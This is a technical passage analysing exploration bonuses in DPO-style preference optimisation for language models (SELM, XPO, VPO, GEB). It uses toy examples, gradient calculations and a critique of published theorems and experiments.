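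When the dataset is fixed, VPO subtracts the second term instead of adding it. Caution is better than optimism here because no new comparisons will correct an overestimated reward. Cen and colleagues show that the resulting policy maximises value against an unfavourable reward function that still fits the data reasonably well. Training pulls the policy towards π_cal, and in their offline language-model experiment they used the known correct answers for π_cal. This amounts to DPO plus some supervised fine-tuning on good answers. If π_cal = π_ref, the offline term penalises KL(π_ref‖π), the same divergence that SELM rewards.

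### XPO's reading of the same term

Xie and colleagues reach a similar loss by a different route. In round t, XPO adds the term

α·Σ_{i≤t} log π(ỹ_i|x_i)

to the DPO loss, which it sums over all preference pairs collected so far. Each pair contains one response from the current policy and one, ỹ_i, from the fixed reference model. The α in this bonus has no factor of β. SELM's pseudocode also omits β, although its derivation includes it, so bonus weights reported for different methods aren't directly comparable.

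To see why lowering the probability of reference responses is a form of optimism, take the optimal policy π* and its value V*(x), which for whole responses is β·log Z(x). They satisfy

V*(x) = r(x,y) − β·log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))

for every response y. Xie and colleagues apply the right-hand side to the policy in training and treat the result as the value that this policy implies. A response's true reward does not change during training, so the less probable the policy makes it, the higher the implied value.

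"Nine" has a reward of 0 and a probability of 0.3 under the reference model. With β = 1, a policy that writes it with probability 0.176 implies a value of 0.53, which is correct for the true rewards. A policy that writes it with probability 0.03 implies a value of 2.30, which would be correct if "two" had a reward of about 4.4. Moving probability away from ordinary answers makes sense only if a much better answer exists, and the next comparisons can test whether one does.

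The relation between value, reward and log-probability also holds when Xie and colleagues treat each token as a separate action. It holds because adding a given token to a given text always produces the same new text. They do not expect DPO's objective to suit environments with random transitions unless it is modified.

XPO's loss is also easier to optimise than those of earlier methods with this global form of optimism. Those methods usually required solving constrained problems that were neither convex nor differentiable. The optimism term still makes XPO's loss non-convex, and Xie and colleagues expect optimisation to become harder as β approaches zero. But the loss is differentiable, so developers can add the bonus to existing DPO code with a one-line change.

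### Does the GEB critique apply to SELM?

Li and colleagues developed the General Exploratory Bonus (GEB) after analysing the plain optimism term, max_π E_π[r] − β·KL(π‖π_ref), which has no baseline. After DPO's substitution this term becomes

β·log Σ_y π_ref(y|x)·(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) = β·log 1 = 0.

They conclude in Lemma 3.1 that adding the term to reward fitting leaves the set of resulting policies unchanged. When they trained models with this bare bonus under the usual KL penalty, the results matched plain DPO's in every reported digit, as expected from identical losses.

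They attribute this formulation to SELM and VPO in the main text, but explain in Appendix B.3 that SELM subtracts a baseline, whose contribution, −E_{y~π_ref}[log π(y|x)], remains when the rest becomes zero. The lemma therefore applies to a simplified version of SELM's objective, but not to the loss SELM actually minimises. VPO's zero-average condition likewise keeps its bonus from vanishing. The lemma also doesn't support the stronger statement in their abstract, that existing bonuses under KL regularisation favour responses the reference model already finds probable, because a constant bonus doesn't favour any response over another.

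That stronger result holds for some other penalties. Li and colleagues consider divergences of the form E_{y~π_ref}[f(u)], where u = π/π_ref and f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. If the penalty is KL(π_ref‖π) instead of KL(π‖π_ref), the bare bonus becomes −β·KL(π_ref‖π). This is SELM's bonus with the opposite sign, and it pulls the policy back towards the reference model. If the penalty is based on the Hellinger distance, the bonus is proportional to the average of √u under the reference model, apart from a constant, and it too is largest when the policies are equal.

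They extend the result to other divergences, including Pearson's χ², but that example appears to be wrong. For χ², the bare bonus is β·(E_{y~π_ref}[u²] − 1), which is zero when the policies are equal and positive otherwise. Their proof finds the point where the derivative is zero, but here that point is the minimum.

Li and colleagues also argue that SELM's baseline cannot be carried over to other divergences, because the rest of the bonus no longer becomes zero. That is true, but the complete bonus still repels the policy from the reference model. With the baseline included it equals

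β·E_{y~π_ref}[(u − 1)·f′(u) − f(u)],

and the convexity of f ensures that this is never negative and is zero when the policies are equal. Take the penalty KL(π_ref‖π) with β = 1, and the policy that gives "seven", "nine" and "two" probabilities of 0.706, 0.176 and 0.118. The bonus is −0.045 without the baseline and 0.060 with it. The missing baseline therefore seems to explain the failure better than the choice of divergence does.

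### GEB's condition and its replacement bonuses

Li and colleagues define optimism by a condition on derivatives. Let B be the bonus and π_s the mixture of policies that generated the data. B is optimistic if

∂/∂π_s(y|x) [ ∂B/∂π(y|x) ] < 0.

The inner derivative measures how strongly the bonus encourages a response. The condition requires this encouragement to be weaker for responses that earlier policies generated often. Since π_s is hard to compute, the reference model replaces it.

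Their general bonus lets the designer choose a positive function u of π and π_ref, which no longer has to be the ratio π/π_ref:

B = β·E_{y~π_ref}[u·f′(u) − f(u)].

Under the usual KL penalty, f(u) = u·log u and the expression in brackets is u. The bonus is then β times the average of u over the reference model's responses. If u depends only on π, any function that decreases as π rises and stays above 1 satisfies the condition. The first three rows of the table are the replacements that Li and colleagues tested, and the last two show how they recover the earlier methods.

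| Bonus under the usual KL penalty | Choice of u | Quantity that training increases |
|---|---|---|
| GEB, linear | 2 − π | −E_{π_ref}[π] |
| GEB, reciprocal | 1/π | E_{π_ref}[1/π] |
| GEB, arctanh | 1 + arctanh(1 − π) | E_{π_ref}[arctanh(1 − π)] |
| SELM and XPO | 1 − log π | −E_{π_ref}[log π] |
| VPO | 1 − (π_cal/π_ref)·log π | −E_{π_cal}[log π] |

SELM and XPO satisfy the condition because 1 − log π falls as π rises. VPO fits the general formula but does not strictly satisfy the condition when π_cal is fixed, because π_ref cancels and the derivative with respect to it is zero. The rejected responses used in practice may bring VPO closer to the condition, since they come from the policies that generated the data.

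The condition is weaker than the optimism the derivation started from, because it depends only on how often earlier policies generated a response, not on how much information the preference data provide about its reward. A string of random characters can be as rare under the reference model as a correct proof that nobody has sampled yet, and the bonus does not distinguish between them. Distinguishing them depends on the preference loss and on how far the model generalises from ranked responses to unranked ones.

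The replacement bonuses also differ greatly in scale. In one set of runs on mathematics problems, Li and colleagues used weights of 50, 0.05 and 0.000005 for the three versions. They recommend tuning the ratio of the bonus to the main loss instead of comparing the weights.

### Which distribution should the bonus push away from?

*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) groups the 2024 methods into one family, all of which add a term α·G(π) to a training objective. SELM, XPO and VPO differ mainly in whose responses G makes less probable.

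In XPO's main algorithm, the bonus has the same target in every round, so it keeps discouraging the initial model's habits after the policy no longer has them, and it doesn't discourage a new habit acquired in the second round. SELM's target moves with the policy, so its bonus does discourage the new habit. But SELM's bonus in the third round contains no record of the first two rounds, so nothing in the bonus itself prevents the policy from returning to responses it has already tried.

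Hong and colleagues avoided this by comparing the agent with several recent policies at once, five in one version. Under XPO's theory, the comparison response can similarly come from an equal mixture of all the policies so far. Such a mixture is closer to π_s in GEB's condition than either the initial model or the previous iterate alone.

*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a fixed calibration distribution π_cal in VPO sets the reward's zero point but also determines which reward differences the optimistic estimate emphasises, and that this can hinder exploration. It describes a refinement by Li and Yan (2025) that sets π_cal to the current policy in each iteration. The next policy then moves away from the one that just generated data, much as in SELM.

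Implementations can narrow the target further by applying the bonus only to rejected responses. Li and colleagues do this so that the bonus does not lower the probability of preferred responses, and they describe it as common practice, citing SELM among others. However, SELM's published pseudocode applies the bonus to the newly sampled response, whatever its rank. If the bonus covers only rejected responses, it no longer maximises KL(π_{t-1}‖π), and the method is closer to VPO with the rejected responses as π_cal.

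Li and colleagues argue that restricting the bonus to rejected responses preserves optimism because those responses lie in low-probability regions. This argument seems backwards, since the bonus lowers the probability of the responses it covers and would make rare ones rarer. A better reason for the restriction is that it keeps the bonus from lowering the probability of preferred responses.

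## How does the bonus change the direction of an update?

Zhang and colleagues distinguish SELM's bonus from a change in the KL coefficient by its effect on the gradient. They argue that in the DPO gradient, the policy's distance from the reference model affects only a scalar in front of each pair, so it sets the size of a step but not its direction. The bonus adds its own gradient, which they say points towards more rewarding responses. In *Exploration-Driven Optimization for Test-Time Large Language Model Reasoning*, Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument for their method, EDO. It adds the same bonus to iterative DPO and to GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores each response against others sampled for the same prompt. They write that a larger KL penalty mainly shrinks updates towards the reference, whereas the bonus changes their direction by discouraging the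 policy from repeatedly concentrating on the previous iterate's dominant responses.

The bonus has a direction of its own, but on average it pushes the model further in the direction the preference loss has already moved it, which can be towards the dominant response.

### When does distance set only the step size?

For a single pair, the claim about DPO is exact. For a batch it holds only while all pairs have the same factor, β·σ(−β·m).

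Suppose a judge prefers "seven" to "nine" and also "two" to "nine". When the policy equals the reference model, each pair's gradient has a factor of β/2, and the summed gradient on the logits of "seven", "nine" and "two" points along (1, −2, 1). If training has since widened the first pair's gap to m = 5 and left the second at zero, with β = 1, the factors are 0.007 and 0.5. The sum now points along (0.007, −0.507, 0.5), so the policy's distance from the reference has rotated the update by about 29 degrees without any bonus.

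SELM resets the reference each round, so all factors are equal at the start of every round, and the claim holds at that point for the whole batch. With a fixed reference, as in XPO, the claim already fails at the start of the second round because the first round has widened some gaps more than others.

### The gradient of the bonus

The following calculation is not from the papers. Take a policy with one adjustable logit per response, and write p for the previous iterate and q for the new policy. Let α multiply the divergence directly, as in SELM's pseudocode, so that the bonus is α·KL(p‖q). Raising the logit of response k by a small amount raises log q_k at the rate 1 − q_k and lowers the log-probability of every other response at the rate q_k. Averaged over responses drawn from p, the rate is p_k − q_k. The bonus rises when this average log-probability falls, so it pushes logit k by

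α·(q_k − p_k).

The bonus exerts no push when a round starts, because q equals p and the divergence is at its minimum. This holds for any network, since the gradient of log π averages to zero over a policy's own samples. Once the policy starts to move, the bonus pushes it further in whichever direction it is moving.

In the prime-number example, p is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) for "seven", "nine" and "two". A judge prefers "seven" to "nine", and nobody has sampled "two". A DPO step that raises the logit for "seven" by 0.1 and lowers the logit for "nine" by 0.1 gives q = (0.641, 0.262, 0.097). The push from the bonus is now α times (0.041, −0.038, −0.003).

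This raises the probability of "seven", the dominant response, which is the opposite of what Li, Zhuang and colleagues describe. It also lowers the probability of "two", a correct answer that no judge has seen. The DPO step didn't change the logit of "two", but its probability fell slightly because "seven" gained more probability than "nine" lost, and the bonus lowers it further.

If the judge had preferred "nine", the same step would have given (0.557, 0.340, 0.103), and the bonus would have raised the probability of "two". In this small model, the probability of an untested response rises if the winner of the comparison was sufficiently less likely than the loser, and otherwise falls. A language model has shared weights instead of a separate logit for each response, so its untested responses need not all move together.

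The optimistic argument for the bonus depended on the reward for "two" being free to rise, but it is also free to fall. The bonus pushes the probability of "two" up if it is above its old value of 0.1 and down if it is below. Suppose judges prefer "seven" to "nine" in two thirds of comparisons, and β = 1. DPO alone settles at probabilities of 0.731 for "seven", 0.183 for "nine" and 0.086 for "two". With the bonus, the probability of "two" continues to fall, because no comparison pushes it back up. A policy that makes "two" more likely would also have a large bonus, but gradient training from the previous iterate does not reach it.

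Zhang and colleagues write the same gradient as an average over the new policy's samples, weighting each sample by exp(−r̂/β), where r̂ is the implicit reward. They interpret this as lowering the probability of responses with low implicit reward. This is correct, but a low implicit reward only means that the response has become less probable since the round began. In the example, "two" became less probable because of a comparison between two other answers.

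### Near the previous iterate, it acts like a smaller β

The bonus and an explicit KL penalty are easiest to compare as adjustments to the reward of a response sampled from q. The penalty adds −β·log(q/p), as in the policy gradient described earlier. The bonus adds α·(1 − p/q). Here the reference model is the previous iterate, as in SELM.

| Change in a response's probability | Penalty adds to its reward | Bonus adds to its reward |
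|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times smaller | +6.9β | −999α |
| 10 times smaller | +2.3β | −9α |
| 10% smaller | +0.105β | −0.111α |
| 10% larger | −0.095β | +0.091α |
| 10 times larger | −2.3β | +0.9α |

For changes of about 10%, the two columns are nearly mirror images. Both divergences have the same second-order approximation around p, half the sum of (q_k − p_k)²/p_k, so the order of the distributions hardly matters for changes this small. The penalty and the bonus together then act like a single penalty with coefficient β − α. If α exceeds β, they push the policy away from its starting point even when all rewards are equal.

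Li, Zhuang and colleagues are right that the bonus is not equivalent to a larger KL coefficient β, but comparing it with a smaller one is more informative. An experiment that compares a method with and without the bonus at the same β cannot show whether the bonus did anything that lowering β would not.

That comparison is exact only for an explicit penalty and small changes. DPO has no explicit penalty, and for the pair "seven" and "nine" its gradient points along (1, −1, 0) whatever the value of β. The bonus adds a small component on "two", which changing β cannot do. With β = 0.1 and α = 0.001, the average push from the bonus after the example step is less than a thousandth of the push from the preference loss. The bonus matters more later in the round, when q is further from p and the factor on a settled pair has shrunk.

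Reinforcement learning algorithms usually penalise this divergence instead of rewarding it. *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (Hsu, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2020) compares standard PPO, which clips updates, with versions that instead penalise KL(π_old‖π) or KL(π‖π_old), where π_old is the policy from the previous iteration. One of its test problems has 100 actions. Half give no reward, one gives an average reward of 1, and the rest give about 0.5.

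Standard PPO got stuck on the mediocre actions in around half of the runs. When a batch contains no example of the best action, raising the probability of the mediocre ones lowers the probability of the best one, so later batches are even less likely to include it. With a learning rate 100 times lower, standard PPO still failed in 15% of runs, while the version that penalised KL(π‖π_old) succeeded in all 20.

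The failure follows the same pattern as the decline of "two". A penalty slows such a decline, whereas the average bonus would speed it up. This is a reason to doubt that moving away from the previous iterate is exploratory in itself. It doesn't show that the bonus harms language models, which, unlike 100 separate actions, share information between related responses.

### Far from the previous iterate, nothing stops it

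The top row of the table shows what happens once a response has become very rare. The penalty's effect on the response's logit approaches zero because the policy hardly ever samples that response. The bonus subtracts an amount that grows as fast as the response's probability shrinks, so the two changes cancel and the bonus's effect on the logit approaches a constant, −α·p_k.

The bonus can outweigh the penalty when an answer's probability is low enough. Suppose all three answers have equal rewards and something has pushed "two" down from 10%, leaving "seven" and "nine" in their old ratio. At 1%, the penalty raises the logit of "two" by 0.024β and the bonus lowers it by 0.090α. At 0.1%, the penalty raises it by 0.005β and the bonus lowers it by 0.099α. If α is a tenth of β, "two" recovers from 1% but not from 0.1%. The penalty and bonus cancel at about 0.26%, and below that the bonus drives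 the probability towards zero.

The whole objective therefore has no maximum. KL(q‖p) can't exceed the logarithm of one over the smallest probability in p, which is 2.3 in this example, while KL(p‖q) grows without limit as q's probability for any response approaches zero. A policy can always increase the objective by making "two" even rarer. Reducing α lowers the tipping point but doesn't remove it.

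Reversing the sign of the bonus gives a well-behaved problem. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) solves the case in which β·KL(π_ref‖π) is the only penalty. Each response then has probability

β·π_ref(y)/(λ − R(y)),

where R is the reward and the constant λ, which is larger than every reward, makes the probabilities add up to one. Every response that the reference model can write keeps some probability. If the divergence is a bonus instead, and there is no other penalty, the same algebra gives α·p(y)/(R(y) − λ), with λ now below every reward. This looks like a solution, but it is the minimum of the objective, because a linear reward plus a convex bonus curves upwards everywhere.

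In DPO, the preference data give some protection against driving a response's probability towards zero. If judges prefer "seven" to "nine" in two thirds of comparisons, pushing "nine" towards zero eventually raises the preference loss by β/3 for each unit its log-probability falls, because "nine" sometimes wins. The bonus grows by 0.3α per unit, so the preference loss outweighs it at any usual setting. Responses that lose their only comparison, or are never compared, lack this protection.

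The theory for all three methods rules out this problem by assumption. Xie and colleagues assume that |log(π/π_ref)| is at most V_max/β for every response and policy under consideration, where V_max is a constant. Zhang and colleagues assume a similar bound, and Cen and colleagues bound the parameters of a linear reward model. These assumptions are common in learning theory, but here they also guarantee that the objective has an optimum.

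In practice, clipping and short training limit how far the bonus pushes the policy. Xie and colleagues clip the log-ratio at 500. Log-ratios add up over tokens, so a 500-token response reaches this limit when the probability of each token has fallen by an average factor of e. Small bonus weights and a few hundred or thousand gradient steps per round probably do more than clipping to keep the policy away from the extreme solutions. The result then depends on when training stops, as it does for DPO on pairs that occur only once.

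### Equally good answers keep their old proportions

No value of β changes the relative probability of two equally rewarded answers. If the bonus could do this with exact rewards, it would have a clear advantage over tuning β.

Take the explicit objective, E_q[r] − β·KL(q‖p) + α·KL(p‖q). Setting its derivative to zero gives, for every response,

log(q/p) + (α/β)·(p/q) = (r − c)/β,

where c is the same for all responses to the prompt. The left side depends only on the ratio q/p. "Seven" and "two" have the same reward, so they satisfy the condition if both have the same ratio, which leaves "two" one sixth as probable as "seven".

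The left side falls until q/p reaches α/β and then rises, so the condition can hold at two different ratios. In the other kind of solution, one of the two answers has less than α/β times its old probability. With equal rewards for all three answers and α = 0.1β, the tipping point at 0.26% is such a solution. It is unstable, so a small disturbance sends the probability of "two" either back up or further towards zero. The bonus therefore does not create a stable solution in which the rarer of two equally good answers catches up.

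*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits the divergence in a way that helps explain the change in direction. KL(π_ref‖π) is the sum of three divergences: one between the total probabilities of correct and incorrect responses, one within the correct responses, and one within the incorrect ones. The last two are weighted by the reference model's probability of each group. When KL(π_ref‖π) is used as a penalty, the part within the correct responses is smallest when their relative probabilities match the reference model's.

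When used as a bonus, that part rewards changing the proportions in either direction. "Two" starts with one seventh of the probability on correct answers. Doubling that share adds 0.040α to the bonus and halving it adds 0.021α, so promoting the rare answer earns a larger bonus. But the slope is zero at the old proportions, so the bonus gradient there doesn't favor either direction. The direction depends on earlier updates, errors in the judge or sampling noise.

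This result is compatible with the optimistic derivation, which concerned rewards that the data had not yet determined. Once judges have compared every answer often enough, the bonus is no longer useful, and Zhang and colleagues expect the preference loss to dominate. The bonus has to help earlier, by making the policy more likely to sample answers such as "two" while their rewards are unknown. On average, its gradient does this only for answers that have already become more probable.

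### What a single sample does

SELM's pseudocode draws one response per prompt, y′, and lowers log π(y′), instead of computing the average over the previous iterate. The push on the logits is α·(1 − q) down for the drawn response and α·q up for each of the others. At the start of a round, the three possible draws have these effects, in multiples of α.

| Drawn response | Chance | Push on "seven" | Push on "nine" | Push on "two" |
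|---|---|---|---|---|
| "seven" | 60% | −0.4 | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| "nine" | 30% | +0.6 | −0.7 | +0.1 |
| "two" | 10% | +0.6 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Average | | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each draw has a clear direction, even though the average is zero. If the draw is "seven", as it usually is, the update lowers the probability of the dominant answer and raises the other two, as the designers intended. If the draw is "two", the update pushes down hardest on the one answer that needed more exploration.

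The logits of the other responses rise in proportion to their probabilities, so common responses benefit most. When the draw is "nine", the probability of "two" falls slightly because its logit rises by only 0.1α, while the probability-weighted average logit rises by 0.16α.

Each prompt gets only one draw per round, so no single prompt receives the average in the last row. Because all prompts update the same weights, the general tendencies in these pushes should largely cancel over thousands of prompts at the start of a round, leaving changes specific to each prompt and some noise. SELM may therefore discourage a model from repeating the answer it just gave, a more modest effect than steering it towards unexplored regions. How much this also discourages rewordings of that answer depends on the network.

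The net effect on the drawn response depends on its rank among the three. If it ranks best, the preference loss raises its probability while the bonus lowers it. With β = 0.1 and α = 0.001, the preference loss is about 50 times as strong at the start, so the bonus only slightly weakens the increase. If the response ranks in the middle, the preference loss doesn't use it, and only the bonus acts on it. The policy then becomes less likely to write this response simply because it wrote it before, even though the ranking model placed it above the rejected one.

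Zhang and colleagues tried values of α from 0.0001 to 0.005 and settled on 0.001 for their Zephyr models and 0.0001 for Llama-3. Li and colleagues, who proposed GEB, found that performance was stable when their bonus term was between a millionth and a hundredth of the main loss. Larger bonuses interfered with learning from preferences, and smaller ones returned the results to the baseline. At these weights the bonus changes most individual updates only slightly, but slight changes can add up if they always have the same sign.

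EDO's version for GRPO also introduces a length effect. GRPO samples a group of responses from π_old, the policy at the start of the update, and EDO averages the bonus over the tokens of each response. Dividing by length breaks the cancellation, because the average gradient of log π(y)/|y|, where |y| is the number of tokens, is not generally zero. At the start of an update, the term acts like a reward proportional to −1/|y|, which favours longer responses. If training refreshes π_old every few steps, q stays close to p, and the length effect may outweigh the intended one. Li, Zhuang and colleagues describe their GRPO derivation as a motivating approximation rather than an exact account of the training objective.

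### Bonuses with a different target or shape

A bonus changes the average update starting with the first step if its target differs from the policy at the start of the round. For a general target distribution π_cal, the bonus pushes logit k by α·(q_k − π_cal,k).

XPO's main algorithm keeps the initial model as the target. If the first round ends at (0.706, 0.176, 0.118), the second begins with a push of α times (0.106, −0.124, 0.018), which continues the movement of the first round. Here the push does favour "two", because the model learned in the first round that "two" is a good answer. But the logit of "two" still falls relative to that of "seven".

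Restricting the bonus to rejected responses changes the direction of each pair's update more directly. The DPO part raises the chosen response and lowers the rejected one with equal weight, and the bonus adds −α·∇log π(y_l). With β = 0.1 and α = 0.001, the downward weight starts 2% larger than the upward one. Once the chosen response's implicit reward exceeds the rejected one's by 5, the DPO weight has shrunk to 0.0007, and the total downward weight is about 2.5 times the upward one. The bonus keeps the same weight as this gap grows, so it continues to lower rejected responses long after DPO has almost stopped raising the chosen ones.

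The replacement bonuses from Li and colleagues have different shapes, and some act from the first step even when the target is the previous iterate. The average pushes on the logits for p = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and q = p, before multiplying by the bonus weight, are as follows.

| Quantity that training increases | "seven" | "nine" | "two" |
|---|---|---|---|
| −E_p[log q], as in SELM | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −E_p[q], GEB linear | −0.084 | +0.048 | +0.036 |
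| E_p[arctanh(1 − q)], GEB arctanh | −0.034 | +0.021 | +0.013 |
| E_p[1/q], GEB reciprocal | +0.8 | −0.1 | −0.7 |

The linear and arctanh versions immediately lower the probability of the dominant response and raise the probabilities of rarer ones, as an exploration bonus should. The linear version is also bounded, which limits the gain from reducing a response's probability to zero.

The reciprocal version does the opposite, because the easiest way to increase the average of 1/q is to make the rarest response rarer. It still satisfies Li and colleagues' optimism condition, which varies the sampling distribution while holding the policy fixed, but the two distributions are the same at the start of a round. The averages in the table do not describe their own runs, which restricted the bonus to rejected responses.

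### What Theorem 5.1 proves

Zhang and colleagues support their reading of the bonus with a theorem. They argue that DPO indiscriminately favours responses it has never seen, and that SELM corrects this by avoiding those with low implicit reward. Theorem 5.1 takes any policy π_ρ, with implicit reward r̂_ρ = β·log(π_ρ/π_ref), and defines π_ρ^min as the policy that minimises

E_{y~π}[r̂_ρ(x,y)] + β·KL(π‖π_ρ).

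The theorem states that minimising the average of log π over the reference model's responses also minimises it over responses from π_ρ^min. Zhang and colleagues interpret this to mean that the policy learns to avoid low-reward text.

The theorem equates a quantity with itself, because the "lowest implicit reward" policy, π_ρ^min, is the reference model. By the usual closed-form solution, π_ρ^min is proportional to π_ρ·exp(−r̂_ρ/β). Since exp(−r̂_ρ/β) equals π_ref/π_ρ, the product is π_ref.

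Under the theorem, the reference model is the low-reward policy for every choice of π_ρ. This is true even if π_ρ assigns 99% probability to "nine" and the reference model assigns 60% to the correct answer, "seven". It is also true if π_ρ equals the reference model, in which case every response has an implicit reward of zero. The theorem's conclusion doesn't depend on any preference data, so we can't use it to determine which responses are good.

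The definition selects the reference model because of its KL term. On average implicit reward alone, another policy can score lower. For the policy (0.706, 0.176, 0.118) with β = 1, the reference model's responses have an average implicit reward of −0.045, while a policy that always writes "nine" has −0.531.

The argument against DPO has a similar weakness. Zhang and colleagues point out that the average of r̂/β over the reference model's responses is −KL(π_ref‖π), which is negative whenever the policy has changed. They take this as a sign that DPO favours unseen responses. But the identity holds for any training method, including one that only moves probability from "nine" to "seven", both of which the judges have seen. Moreover, SELM's bonus increases KL(π_ref‖π), so if a large value were evidence of indiscriminate extrapolation, the bonus would make the problem worse.

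SELM's implicit-reward measurements need the same caution. After the first round, SELM gave higher implicit rewards than DPO to both the chosen and the rejected responses in a held-out test set. After the second round, SELM's own samples had higher implicit rewards than DPO's on most prompts. If each model scores its own samples, the average implicit reward is β·KL(π‖π_ref), so the second result means that SELM had moved further from its reference model, which a weaker KL penalty would also tend to cause. Showing that SELM's answers were better requires a judge other than the policy itself.

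## Is deliberate exploration needed, and does the bonus provide it?

There is stronger support for a bonus than Theorem 5.1. Xie and colleagues prove that online DPO, which explores only through the randomness of its own sampling, can fail for a number of rounds that grows exponentially in 1/β. They also prove that XPO avoids this exponential growth under certain conditions. Later work confirms the risk, but researchers disagree about when the benefits of optimism outweigh its drawbacks and what form it should take.

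### How online DPO gets stuck

Proposition 2.1 needs only one prompt and two responses. The usual answer has a reward of 0.5 and the better answer a reward of 1. The initial model writes the better answer with probability ε = exp(−1/(8β)), or about one in 268,000 at β = 0.01. Training chooses between the initial model and the optimum of the penalised objective, which almost always writes the better answer.

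Online DPO draws both responses from the current policy. If both are the usual answer, the judge compares a response with itself. The loss is log 2 for either policy, so the data provide no basis for switching. Xie and colleagues break the tie in favour of the initial model. Their proof depends on this choice, which is realistic because the DPO gradient of such a pair is zero.

With probability about 37%, the better answer never appears in the first 1/(2ε) = ½·exp(1/(8β)) rounds, which is about 32 rounds at β = 0.03 and 134,000 at β = 0.01. During those rounds the policy stays at least 1/8 below the optimum. The true shortfall is closer to 3/8, because the better answer raises the reward by 0.5 and the KL penalty by 1/8. The same argument applies to iterative DPO and to DPO on a fixed dataset.

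The bound falls quickly as β rises, but the proof uses a different initial model for each β, so the bound doesn't show that a larger KL coefficient would help. If the initial model is the same at every β and produces the better answer once in 268,000 responses, online DPO takes equally long to sample that answer whatever β is, because until then it keeps sampling from the unchanged initial model.

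Raising β changes the optimal policy but doesn't help the model find the better answer any sooner. The optimal odds of the better answer over the usual one are about ε·exp(0.5/β), so the better answer is more probable only if β is below 0.04. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy gives the better answer about once in 1,800 responses. The initial model's objective is then within 0.0001 of the optimum, so failing to find the better answer barely lowers it.

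A real experiment may never sample an answer this rare. Xie and colleagues generated about 120,000 responses over three rounds, each with about 20,000 prompts and two responses per prompt. A kind of answer that appears once in 268,000 responses would have roughly a 36% chance of appearing at all. The proposition leaves out generalisation, though. A language model can become more likely to write an answer it has never sampled by learning from a related prompt.

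The proposition applies only when β is below about 0.087. The XPO experiments used β = 0.1, for which the formula would give fewer than two rounds.

### What XPO guarantees

In the two-response problem, XPO's bonus breaks the first-round tie between the initial model and the optimal policy by favoring the one that gives the usual answer a lower log-probability. At β = 0.01, that log-probability is about 0 under the initial model and −37.5 under the optimal policy. XPO therefore selects the optimal policy for any positive bonus weight, and the next round almost certainly samples the better answer.

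Theorem 3.1 extends this to many prompts and responses. After T rounds, with probability at least 1 − δ,

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ c·(V_max + R_max)·e^(2R_max)·√( C_cov·log(|Π|T/δ)·log²T / T ).

J is the expected reward minus the KL penalty, π* is its optimum, and π̂ is the best policy from any round, which the developer would identify with validation data. Π is the set of candidate policies, R_max is the range of the rewards, V_max/β is the assumed limit on |log(π/π_ref)|, and c is a constant. Halving the error takes about four times as many rounds. Unlike the lower bound for online DPO, this bound has no factor exponential in 1/β.

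C_cov is the coverability of the candidate policies:

C_cov = min_μ max_{π∈Π, y} π(y)/μ(y).

Coverability measures how well the best single distribution μ can cover everything that any candidate policy might write. For one prompt, it equals the sum over all responses of the highest probability any candidate gives that response. In the two-response example, this sum is just under 2. If μ had to be the initial model, the corresponding ratio would be about 268,000. Earlier guarantees for passive exploration depend on that larger number, so XPO's improvement over them is real.

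Coverability can still be enormous. If the candidate policies include, for each of a million responses, one that almost always writes it, C_cov is about a million. Xie and colleagues' general upper limit is the vocabulary size raised to the power of the response length. The guarantee is therefore informative only if the candidate policies concentrate on a limited set of responses, and this is hard to check for a language model.

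The proof starts from an identity. Let e(y) = β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − r(y) be the error of a policy's implicit reward, up to a constant. For any distribution ν,

J(π*) − J(π) = β·E_{y~ν}[log π(y) − log π*(y)] + E_{y~π}[e(y)] − E_{y~ν}[e(y)].

XPO's main algorithm uses the initial model as ν. The bonus lowers the first term, and the preference loss reduces the difference between the last two. In the two-response example, if π is still the initial model, the last two terms cancel and the whole shortfall of about 3/8 is in the first term, which DPO has no mechanism to reduce.

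The optimal policy is a candidate, and its first term and prediction error are both zero. A policy that minimises the XPO loss must therefore do at least as well on the two combined, apart from sampling noise. This limits its errors on past data. Coverability extends that limit to new responses, because successive policies can concentrate only so often on responses that earlier ones rarely generated. Choosing α to balance the terms gives the theorem.

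### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem requires the optimal policy to be among the candidates and the log-ratios to be bounded. It also assumes that training finds the global minimum of a non-convex loss, a demanding condition for a method meant to reach distant policies.

The two-response example shows why. If the policy has one adjustable logit per answer and takes plain gradient steps of size one, each sample of the usual answer moves each logit by only α·ε. By a rough calculation that is not from the paper, the better answer becomes common after about 1/(2αε) steps, which is 134,000/α steps at β = 0.01. The bonus therefore removes the long wait from the rounds, but the optimisation then needs many gradient steps instead. Adam or shared weights could reduce that number considerably, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that they do.

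The factor e^(2R_max) is also large. It is about 400 for a reward range of 3, which corresponds to a 95% win rate, and the number of rounds grows with its square, about 163,000. The theorem prescribes a bonus weight proportional to β·e^(−2R_max), so the weight shrinks as the reward range grows.

Finally, the second response in each pair must come from a suitable source. The general theorem allows sources besides the initial model, such as a mixture of all policies so far, but its guarantee uses a different measure of difficulty, which Xie and colleagues bound by coverability only when the second source is fixed. They warn that drawing both responses from the current policy can prevent adequate exploration at small β, even if the initial model covers the good answers well.

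In their experiments, however, they drew both responses from the current policy. They set the bonus weight to 0.00001 in the first round, 0.000005 in the second and zero in the third. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the models they trained.

### When optimistic comparisons carry no information

*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) proves that the warning is justified for VPO, which also draws both responses from the current policy. Its example has one right answer with a reward of 1 and two wrong answers with a reward of 0. The initial model gives each answer a third of the time, so poor coverage is not the problem. VPO's bonus pushes the new policy away from the responses of a calibration policy, which gives the right answer more than half the time.

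The first pair misses the right answer with probability 4/9. When that happens, the right answer's reward relative to the wrong ones is unknown, and the optimistic estimate sets it as low as the reward range allows. The policy then writes the right answer with probability at most exp(−r_max/β), where r_max is the largest reward the model may assign. Later rounds compare the wrong answers with each other, which gives no information about the right one.

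With probability at least 16%, the policy stays at least 0.5 below the optimum for ½·exp(r_max/β) rounds, or about 11,000 rounds when r_max = 1 and β = 0.1. Here optimism makes a common answer rare, whereas online DPO failed to find an answer that was already rare.

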